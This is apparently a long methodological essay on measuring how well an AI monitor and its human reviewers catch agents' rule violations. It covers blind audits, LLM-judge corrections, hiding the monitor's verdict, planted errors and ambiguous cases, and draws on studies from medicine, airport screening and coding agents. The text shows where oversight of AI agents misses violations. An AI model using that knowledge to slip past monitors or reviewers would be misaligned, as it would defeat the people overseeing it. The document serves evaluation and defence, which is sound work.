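An auditor who finds no violations in a random sample of both-cleared cases can only put an upper limit on the share that are violations. If that share is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30.

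The limit is a small percentage, but it applies to 178,250 cases. The last column below combines this limit with the audit's estimates for the other three cells.

| Both-cleared cases checked, no violations found | Upper limit on the share | Upper limit on missed violations | Monitor's sensitivity could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5,348 | 57% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,070 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 267 | 90% |

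In the running example, the cell contains 1,360 violations. A spot check of 100 cases would find none of them 46% of the time, and a check of 500 would find none about 2% of the time. An organisation that finds nothing in a small spot check and reports that its monitor and reviewer miss nothing may just have been lucky.

### Using an AI judge to stretch the labels

Because blind labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to combine a few of them with many cheap judgments from a language model, called an LLM judge. Suppose an LLM judge marks each of the monitor's 200,000 verdicts as right or wrong. It accepts 95% of the right verdicts and 30% of the wrong ones, though the organisation doesn't know these rates. Overall it accepts 91.3% of the verdicts, which underestimates the monitor's true accuracy of 94.25%. The organisation also has an auditor label 500 random actions blind.

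The first way to combine them dates from 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. It is the formula that converted a reviewer's approval rate into the AI's accuracy, now with the LLM in the reviewer's place:

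$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat r-\hat\alpha}{\hat s-\hat\alpha}.$$

Here *r* is the share of all verdicts that the LLM accepts, and the 500 labels supply estimates of *s* and α, the shares of right and wrong verdicts it accepts. With the true rates, the result is (0.9126 − 0.30)/0.65, or 94.25%. The variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-\alpha)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0}\right],$$

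where *n* is the number of verdicts the LLM judges, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts among the labelled cases. More LLM judgments shrink only the first term. If the LLM accepts wrong verdicts nearly as often as right ones, *s* − α is small and all three terms grow.

The second way is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with the LLM's acceptance rate for all cases and corrects it by the LLM's average error on the labelled ones:

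$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat r + (\bar y-\bar w).$$

In this formula, $\bar y$ is the share of labelled verdicts that the auditor found right and $\bar w$ is the share that the LLM accepted. In the example, the LLM's acceptance rate is on average 3.0 points below the auditor's, so the method adds about 3.0 points to 91.3%. A later version adds a number λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the LLM:

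$$\hat\theta_{\lambda} = \bar y+\lambda\,(\hat r-\bar w).$$

Setting λ to 0 ignores the LLM, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Here, that λ is about 0.44.

| Method, with 500 blind labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.04 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.64 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 0.88 points |

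Two of the three methods that use the LLM do worse than the labels alone. With the best λ, the 500 labels are as informative as about 700 would be on their own, a useful but modest gain from 200,000 extra judgments.

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it uses the labels only to learn the LLM's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the monitor's accuracy. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between the answers of two chatbots, using a random 10% of the choices as labels. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

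For right-or-wrong judgments, the most precise estimator they derive is simple. The analyst finds how often the monitor is right among the verdicts the LLM accepted and among those it rejected, then averages the two rates, weighting each by the size of its group. This is the same calculation as weighting an audit by cell.

Rogan–Gladen's one real advantage, shown by Lee and colleagues, is that it remains unbiased when the monitor's accuracy differs between the labelled cases and the rest, as long as the LLM's error rates stay the same. If the monitor's accuracy fell to 85% after the organisation collected its labels, Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 85%, but prediction-powered inference would give 88% with λ at 1 and 92% with λ at 0.44. Estimates that rely more on the old labels react more slowly to a change. Labelling a fresh random sample would solve this for every method.

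The LLM's error rates may also change with the model being judged. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions, and the gap *s* − α was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Someone who measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another can therefore rank the two models in the wrong order. In the biology test, reusing the rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

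### Does the judge save any labels?

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) compares direct audits with calibrated judges. It uses questions with known answers, so the researchers could simulate audits by revealing only some of the answers and then check the estimates against the full set.

The direct audits used GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, grouped by the model's stated confidence. Each audit drew random samples from every group and was repeated 5,000 times. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error (root-mean-square error) was 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped a little. Dividing the labels equally between groups raised the error to 4.6 points because it left fewer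 labels for the large group.

The researchers then had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they calculated how many human labels the Rogan–Gladen correction would need to match the precision of a simple random audit. Using the judge required fewer labels than the audit in only six pairs, and in none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. The comparison favoured the judges, because it assumed unlimited judging and a free choice of how many right and wrong answers to label.

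A judge's overall accuracy did not reliably show whether using it would reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time about GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time about the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and calibrating it would have taken about 30% fewer labels than a direct audit. Overall accuracy can mislead because even a judge that accepts nearly everything can score well when most answers are right.

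Lee and colleagues derive a condition that helps explain why so few pairs qualify. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, with accuracy *q*, it beats a human-only audit with the same number of labels only when

$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

When the judged model is right half the time, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time. The monitor is right 94.25% of the time, so its judge would have to be right more than 95% of the time on both kinds of verdict. An organisation with a judge that accurate might want to use it as the monitor. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's choices between chatbots, and none met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

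Running the judge also costs money. For the six pairs where it reduced the number of human labels needed, it saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from 9 cents to about 22 dollars. Thoroughly investigating an agent's actions would usually cost more than that, so the judge's price is a weaker objection than its accuracy.

These counts apply to Rogan–Gladen. With the best λ, prediction-powered inference can't do worse than the labels alone in a large enough sample, because the analyst can always set λ to 0. In small samples, estimating λ from the same few labels adds error. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried prediction-assisted estimation on workers' ratings of AI responses and found no consistent gain. The median ratio of the assisted estimate's standard deviation to that of the estimate from human labels alone was 1.00, and the assisted intervals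 were wider at every labelling budget. The judges' scores helped little because they predicted individual workers' ratings very poorly.

### When the labels come from influenced reviewers

Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both treat the human labels as the truth and estimate what the labellers would have said about all the cases. An organisation with 200,000 reviewed verdicts could take its labels from the log for free, but those labels come from reviewers who had seen the monitor's answers. In the running example, the copying reviewer's verdict matches the monitor's in 95.75% of cases, so both corrections would estimate 95.75%. That figure is the monitor's rate of agreement with a person who has seen its answer, not its accuracy.

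With 5,000 such labels, the 95% interval runs from 95.2% to 96.3%, which excludes the true accuracy of 94.25%. The error could be much larger, since the random monitor described earlier would have the same interval with a true accuracy of 84%. Adding an LLM judge can narrow the interval but can't correct the estimate. Copying also narrows the interval, because it pushes measured accuracy toward 100%, where estimates of a share are more precise.

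Analysts can sometimes also correct for mistakes in the labels. An appendix to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that an analyst who knows the labellers' error rates can recover the LLM judge's true error rates. This requires the labellers' and the LLM judge's errors to be independent given the truth, which is unlikely if both saw the monitor's verdict.

If the labels are blind, the correction still works when the LLM has seen the monitor's verdict. Deferring to the monitor would make the LLM a worse judge, but the blind labels would show how often it accepts wrong verdicts, and the correction would account for that. The same applies to the human reviewer, so an organisation can use all 200,000 of the reviewer's verdicts as the predictions, in place of the LLM's, and the auditor's blind verdicts as the labels.

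## Experiments on the reviewer: hiding the AI's answer and planting known errors

A blind audit requires an auditor who can establish the truth in thousands of cases. An organisation can learn some of the same things with less investigation by hiding the monitor's verdict in some cases, asking reviewers to commit to a judgment before they see the verdict, or planting verdicts that it knows are wrong. The first two designs measure how much the monitor influences reviewers. Planted errors measure what share of the monitor's mistakes reviewers catch, and if an expert also checks the reviewers' corrections, the organisation can use that catch rate to estimate the monitor's accuracy.

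### Hiding the answer in a random share of cases

In this design, software hides the monitor's verdict from the reviewer in randomly chosen cases and records it for later comparison. Because of the random selection, these cases resemble the rest on average, so any difference beyond sampling error in how often the reviewer and monitor agree must come from seeing the verdict.

In the running example, the reviewer agrees with the monitor in 89.4% of cases when the verdict is hidden and 95.75% when it is visible. Disagreement therefore falls from 10.625% to 4.25%, and the copying rate is

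$$c = 1-\frac{0.0425}{0.10625} = 0.60.$$

Hiding the verdict in only 1,000 cases would estimate this figure with a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The analyst can also calculate it separately for flags and clearances. Here both come to 60%, but real reviewers might defer more to one than the other.

The hidden cases also help show which of the three scenarios described earlier produced the log. All three give the same counts when the reviewer can see the monitor's verdicts, but they would lead to different levels of agreement when the reviewer can't.

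| Scenario | Agreement, verdict visible | Agreement, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 95.75% | 89.4% |
| No copying | 95.75% | 95.75% |
| Random monitor | 95.75% | 84.0% |

An agreement rate of 89.4% in the hidden cases rules out the other two, but it doesn't show how accurate the monitor is. Either the reviewer or the monitor could be flawless and the other right 89.4% of the time, and both possibilities fit all the visible and hidden counts. If the reviewer is flawless, copying lowers the reviewer's accuracy from 100% to 93.6%. If the monitor is flawless, copying raises the reviewer's accuracy from 89.4% to 95.75%. So the experiment can't show whether copying does harm until someone establishes the truth for a sample of cases.

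Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare error rates in their bail experiment because they knew some of the outcomes. Their method also requires that the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, so that showing it can affect what happens later only through the judge's decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a medical experiment with the same design, in which clinicians received an AI's advice on all but one randomly selected case. The researchers also simulated how good treatment would have been if clinicians had always followed the advice, using the unaided decisions that happened to match it.

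Hiding verdicts case by case can underestimate how often reviewers copy the monitor in normal use, if their habits change with experience. Suppose a reviewer copies 30% of the time when first shown verdicts, and this rate rises steadily with the share of cases that show a verdict, reaching 60% when all of them do. In an experiment that hides half of the verdicts, the reviewer copies only 45% of the time. Hiding 5% of them gives 58.5%, which is close enough to 60% for most purposes.

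Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, find that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They propose a design in which some people always see the algorithm's output, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at different times. The design can separate the effect of seeing a first recommendation from the effect of growing used to recommendations. It can also show whether people judge worse on their own after relying on the algorithm for a while.

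Their design needs many people, though. In their simulations of growing automation bias, when past exposure had a strong effect, the design beat case-by-case hiding only with more than about 175 decision-makers. When the effect was weak, it needed more than about 3,700. A team of ten reviewers would probably do better hiding a small random share of verdicts and accepting a little bias.

Hiding a verdict can also deprive the reviewer of a useful warning. The organisation can limit this harm by revealing the verdict as soon as the reviewer has recorded a judgment, before anyone acts on that judgment.

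### Judging first and seeing the answer later

If reviewers do this in every case, the organisation gets a blind judgment and a final judgment each time. In the running example, the blind judgments would disagree with the monitor in 21,250 cases. If the reviewer then switched to the monitor's verdict in 60% of those, the final log would be identical to the copying reviewer's, but the organisation would know which 12,750 verdicts had changed.

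An expert could then check whether seeing the monitor's verdict helps by reviewing a random sample of only the cases where the reviewer changed their judgment, because the reviewer's accuracy on the other cases stays the same. In this example, half of the changes would correct a mistake and half would introduce one. The monitor's accuracy would remain unknown, as it does when the verdicts are hidden.

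In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this design to test an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73.

Part of that gain may come from the reference standard, because the researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The experts also agreed with one another more in the second round. Dong and colleagues rightly take this as independent evidence that the AI made their judgments more consistent, but people who all see the same suggestion will become more consistent even if it is wrong. No group rescored the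 videos without the AI, so some of the improvement may also come from seeing them a second time.

This design takes more time, as Langner and colleagues found when their annotators worked without the model's labels, so an organisation might use it for a random sample of a few per cent of cases.

Reviewers who know they will see the AI's answer may also put less effort into their first judgment. Dong and colleagues couldn't test for this, because every expert went through both rounds. The drop in effort might not show up in the agreement rate either. Suppose the reviewer in the running example clears one case in five without looking, planning to reconsider after seeing the monitor's verdict. Their first judgments catch 64% of violations instead of 80%, but their agreement with the monitor rises from 89.4% to 89.75%, because most actions are harmless and the monitor clears most of them.

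Reviewers who delay the work can be detected because the share of cases they flag falls from 8.75% to 7%. To check for this, an organisation could tell reviewers in some randomly chosen cases that their first judgment is final, and compare how often they flag those cases and the others. Otherwise it might mistake a reviewer who delayed the work for one who deferred to the monitor.

Reviewers may also become attached to a judgment once they have recorded it. In the *EduPanel* study, experts changed only 17% of their ratings where the AI's score was correct. In the experiment with conversations about COVID-19, majorities chose GPT-4's labels more than twice as often when they saw them from the start. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people who judge first may defer less than people who see the answer at once. Judging first may well improve the final decisions, but for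 the same reason, experiments that use it may not measure how much reviewers copy the AI in the ordinary workflow.

### Planting errors

An organisation can measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch by mixing known wrong outputs with ordinary ones. Reviewers see the AI's answers as usual, so the result includes the effect of copying them. Adding known correct outputs shows how often reviewers object without good reason.

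Dong and colleagues planted errors in the second round of their study. They replaced 34 of the AI's 120 scores with scores at least two points away, and kept 26 of these for the analysis after removing unsuitable ones. They had told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong", but not that anyone had altered the scores. An expert caught a planted error by rating their agreement with it at 1 or 2 out of 5. By this measure, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They therefore let through 90% of right outputs and 56% of wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of

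$$\frac{0.90}{0.56} \approx 1.6.$$

An expert is only about 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct output as a wrong one. An objection is more informative, because an expert is 4.4 times as likely to object to a wrong output as to a correct one.

Without planting errors, the researchers would have had little to measure, because only six of the 86 scores they left alone were more than a point from the correct score. But the catch rate depends on which errors they planted. Experts caught 29% of errors of two points, 41% of errors of three points and 55% of errors of four. They also caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

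Planted errors have produced similar findings in software development. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing its mistakes, a result cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In two of the six, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. In one, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them.

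Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task, so a study with different tasks could easily have reported a much higher or lower average. Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but their tests or questions produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. They misread the evidence in five of those 35. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

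An organisation therefore can't replace planted errors by counting reviewers' checks or asking how sure they feel. Reviewers' speed doesn't reliably indicate their accuracy either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of a web-browsing agent's actions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

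### From a catch rate to the monitor's accuracy

A catch rate makes it possible to estimate how many errors nobody noticed. In the running example, the copying reviewer corrects some of the monitor's missed violations, and an expert confirms 640 of these corrections. Suppose the reviewer catches 32% of planted misses, meaning real violations that the software presents as cleared by the monitor. If the reviewer catches genuine misses at the same rate, the monitor must have missed

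$$\frac{640}{0.32} = 2{,}000$$

violations in all, which is the true number. The other 1,360 are still in the log as cleared by both.

The reviewer catches 38% of the planted false flags. The expert confirms that the reviewer was right to overturn 3,610 of the monitor's flags, which implies 9,500 false flags in total. The monitor raised 17,500 flags, so 8,000 were real violations, and its sensitivity is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. As in discrepant resolution, the expert examines only the cases where the reviewer and the monitor disagree, but the planted errors make it possible to estimate how many mistakes remain where they agree.

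Everything depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the genuine ones. If planted misses are easier, and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the same sum gives

$$\frac{640}{0.60} \approx 1{,}067.$$

The organisation would then overlook nearly half of the monitor's misses and estimate its sensitivity at 88%. Planting more errors of the same kind would make this wrong figure more precise without correcting it. Even if the planted errors are representative, a small number of them leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 100 planted misses and an observed catch rate of 32%, the 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 1,560 to 2,800, and with 500 it runs from about 1,770 to 2,290.

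Sorting errors by difficulty helps. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of planted misses involving blatant violations and 20% of those involving subtle ones. The expert sorts the 640 confirmed corrections the same way and finds 360 blatant and 280 subtle. The total is then 360/0.60 + 280/0.20 = 600 + 1,400 = 2,000 again. The organisation doesn't need to know beforehand how common each kind is. But if reviewers never catch one kind of error, it will never appear among their corrections, and only a blind audit can find it.

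### Making planted errors realistic

Airports have long faced this problem, because real bombs and guns are too rare in hand luggage to show how well screeners detect threats. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The airport records the share of these weapons that each screener detects, and the screener gets regular feedback.

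In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjustment for the mix of images, the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects or float at an odd angle. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners considered 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

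Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overestimates the share of real threats that screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. Planted errors that are somewhat too easy can therefore still be used to identify which reviewers need training, but not to estimate the number of missed violations.

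Planted errors that the reviewer recognises as fakes inflate the measured catch rate. If the reviewer in the running example spotted 34% of planted misses as fakes and caught 32% of the rest, the measured catch rate would be 55%. The organisation would then estimate about 1,160 missed violations instead of 2,000.

Planting errors in the AI's output raises a further difficulty, because the organisation has to fake a mistake by the monitor as well as a violation. The easiest method is to take a known violation and reverse the monitor's verdict. But the monitor usually catches blatant violations, so the ones it really misses are probably harder to spot, on average, than a random violation whose verdict was reversed.

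Reusing the monitor's own past mistakes avoids this, as long as the organisation doesn't take them only from the reviewers' corrections, which include only mistakes that somebody caught. In the audit described earlier, the auditor found 75 violations that only the reviewer had flagged and 15 that both the monitor and the reviewer had cleared. After weighting, the 15 represent about two-thirds of all the monitor's misses, so about two-thirds of the planted misses should resemble them. With so few originals, the organisation would have to write new variations and have an expert compare them with the real ones.

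Screening planted errors for quality can also make them too easy. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that experts couldn't verify from the video itself, because it would be unfair to expect experts to notice them. But experts face such errors in real work. One video in the study placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it.

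The position of a planted error also matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through, long before its effects became visible. An error planted in the last few lines of a log would be easier to find than a mistake like that.

### How rare planted errors should be

Reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop expecting one. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment that added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed only 12% of the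 cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Either way, a catch rate from a test session would have been a misleading guide to the rate in daily work. The *EduPanel* study has the same limitation, since its experts saw wrong scores far more often than the AI would normally produce them.

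Evans and colleagues added cases slowly enough that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the mammograms. The increase would be smaller for the organisation in the running example. Violations make up 1.1% of the actions its monitor clears, and 500 planted misses spread over the whole period would raise that to only 1.4%.

### When reviewers know about planted errors

Researchers often keep planted errors secret. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 55 programming students used a tool that sometimes suggested a wrong line of code, such as one that counted down when the student needed to count up. The researchers didn't warn the students, because a warning would have defeated the purpose. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with a single keystroke missed more of the wrong lines, though this is partly inevitable, since anyone who accepts every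 suggestion also accepts the wrong ones.

Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well students did on the task. One reason may be that students could accept a wrong line and fix it later. An organisation should therefore count a planted error as missed only once the reviewer's verdict is final.

The coding-agent experiment suggests that suspicion makes reviewers catch more errors. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. One participant said the results "made me think that there might be a trap", and so checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the rise. Still, if reviewers fixed 27.8% of errors in ordinary work, an organisation that used the 51.4% rate to estimate the total would find only about half the true number.

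This alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

Planted errors are hard to keep secret in a permanent programme, and secrecy may not be necessary. Airport screeners know that projected threats exist. If reviewers know that some cases are fake but can't tell which, they have to treat every case as a possible test, and any extra care also benefits the real ones. The catch rate then describes the reviewers' ordinary work, because planted errors are part of that work. It would no longer apply if the organisation stopped planting errors or if reviewers learned to recognise them. For example, screeners who looked for signs of a fake image instead of a weapon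 would do well on the test but get worse at finding real weapons.

### Planting errors in live work

A planted error must not cause the harm that the reviewer is there to prevent. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms fictitious names and numbers and kept the readings out of official records. When a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the system revealed that it was a test, so that no one would try to call in a fictitious patient. For an AI monitor, the safest planted cases are invented actions or copies of past ones, which can't run whatever the reviewer decides. Reversing the monitor's verdict on a live action is riskier, because a reviewer who accepts a false clearance would let a real violation through unless other software blocked it.

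Reviewers have interests as well. The radiologists gave written consent to take part in a study that an ethics board had approved. The students consented without knowing about the wrong suggestions, and their university's board reviewed that deception. An employer could follow the radiology example by telling reviewers that it will plant errors, but not when, and explaining what it will do with the results.

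Those results can affect people's jobs. Under European Union rules, many airports must retrain screeners who detect too few projected threats, and the screeners must pass a test before returning to work. Scoring individuals fairly requires many planted cases, because a reviewer who catches 32% of errors in the long run could, by chance, score anywhere from about 12% to 52% on a set of 20.

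## When blind judges are unreliable or the case has no clear answer

The calculations for the blind audit assumed that the auditor is always right. Hiding the monitor's verdict stops it from influencing the auditor, but doesn't make the auditor better at recognising a violation. Auditor mistakes on cases that the monitor got right usually make the monitor look less accurate than it is, while well-hidden violations that both overlook tend to make it look more accurate. When the rules don't settle a case, the monitor's score depends on how the evaluator chooses to count it.

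### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose the auditor is the expert from the latent class example, who catches 90% of violations and clears 98% of harmless actions. If the organisation treats this expert's blind verdicts as the truth, the monitor's score depends on which cases the expert gets wrong.

| Expert's mistakes | Monitor's sensitivity | Monitor's specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
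| None (the truth) | 80.0% | 95.0% | 94.25% |
| Independent of the monitor's | 57.7% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| Half independent, half on cases the monitor also gets wrong | 75.0% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| All on cases the monitor also gets wrong | 92.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

The expert is right about 97.6% of actions in every row except the first, yet the measured sensitivity can be 22 points too low or 12 points too high. As with the blind reviewer, the low figure occurs because most of the expert's false alarms count as violations that the monitor missed.

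Independent mistakes are easier to deal with. Taking the majority verdict of three such experts would bring the measured sensitivity to 78.3%, if they also err independently of one another. An analyst who knows the expert's error rates can instead use the formulas derived in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* analyzes samples from 623 patients who might have had a campylobacter infection. Laboratories had long judged new tests against bacterial culture, which misses some infections. The researchers' model allowed for culture's mistakes and estimated a higher sensitivity and specificity for every new test than the comparison with culture did.

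Neither a majority vote nor those formulas correct for mistakes that the judges share with the AI. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* simulates a classifier that is no better than a coin toss and scores it against a reference standard that is wrong in 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. The two agree on the 50% of cases that the classifier gets right and the 30% that both get wrong, so the classifier appears to be 80% accurate.

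When judges share only some mistakes with the AI, the direction of the bias can depend on how common positives are. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a test and a reference standard that each have 80% sensitivity and specificity and moderately related errors. The measured sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the measured specificity is biased in the opposite direction. The third row of the table shows the pattern for rare positives.

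Some cases seem to be hard for both people and AI. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the first three suggestions. In one of the study's two datasets, the AI was right in 82% of cases where a panel of three dermatologists all agreed and 63% of cases where all three disagreed. Individual dermatologists were right in 92% and 62% of these cases, respectively. These figures don't show whether the disputed cases had an answer that was hard to find or had no clear answer.

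### Cases with no determinate answer

A hard case has an answer that more evidence would reveal, but an indeterminate case would have no clear answer even if the auditor knew everything about it. This can happen when a rule forbids agents to share "more customer data than necessary" without specifying who decides what is necessary.

Suppose the log contains another 5,000 actions that the rules don't settle, and the monitor flagged 2,000 of them. Its sensitivity is still 80% if the evaluator leaves these actions out. It is 67% if they all count as violations, and 72% if auditors in effect toss a coin for each one. It is 83% if the auditors resolve them as the monitor does, which could easily happen if the monitor learned from labels the same team produced. None of these figures is the correct one, so the evaluator should report how many cases were indeterminate and how the score changes depending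 on how they are counted.

Evaluators often don't know how many cases have no clear answer, because they ask for a yes or no every time. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. Two people may agree that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable, yet pick different answers when they have to choose one. An AI may break such ties differently from people and get a lower score for disagreements that exist only because of the forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models on rating the toxicity of online comments. The model that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they would have chosen by allowing for cases with more than one reasonable answer.

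A majority vote makes this problem harder to see. It cancels out independent mistakes, but it also turns a three-to-two split over an ambiguous case into a single label that looks as certain as any other. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes this point about the classification of bone marrow cells, on which trained pathologists often differ. An AI that matches such labels 94% of the time may not match clinical reality 94% of the time. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends scoring the AI against the probability of each label, so that the result reflects splits among the judges. It notes that even pathologists examining tissue, the usual standard for diagnosing skin cancer, agreed with a kappa of only about .5 on 60 melanoma cases.

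### Scoring the same answers twice

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much indeterminate cases can matter. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student judged the images twice, 28 days apart, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order. In the AI session, students recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their diagnosis.

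The images came from a public repository that grades knees from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The researchers chose 25 images graded 0 and 25 graded 2 or higher, leaving out those graded 1 (doubtful). A radiologist and two trainees then graded all 50 again, without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's output or the students' answers, and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, meaning indeterminate. Of the other 27, they agreed with the repository on 22 and changed five from healthy to diseased.

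The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the repository's labels, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). When scored against the panel's labels, accuracy on the 27 determinate images rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). The AI's own score also depended on the labels. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means students were more likely to be right with the AI than without it. The AI's accuracy in the last two rows is calculated from the study's counts.

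| Reference standard | Images | AI's accuracy | Students' odds ratio with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 70% | 1.23 |
| Panel, indeterminate images left out | 27 | 78% | 1.16 |
| Panel, indeterminate images counted as healthy | 50 | 70% | 1.02 |
| Panel, indeterminate images counted as diseased | 50 | 60% | 1.11 |

Only the first odds ratio is statistically significant. Answering "diseased" every time would have matched the AI's 78%, because 21 of the 27 remaining knees were diseased.

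Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 images that the panel couldn't classify. Judged by the repository's labels, students who had seen the AI's answer corrected 116 diagnoses on those images and changed 26 from right to wrong. On the other 27 images, they corrected 68 and changed 33 from right to wrong. The AI had learned from other images with the repository's labels, and Baltay and colleagues conclude that it steered students towards the repository's answers for doubtful knees. That raises the score but doesn't show that anyone became better at recognising osteoarthritis.

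The students' catch rate also changed, from 48% of the AI's wrong answers under the repository's labels to 65% under the panel's, partly because the two figures cover different images. The reliability of a catch rate therefore depends on how accurately the labels identify wrong answers.

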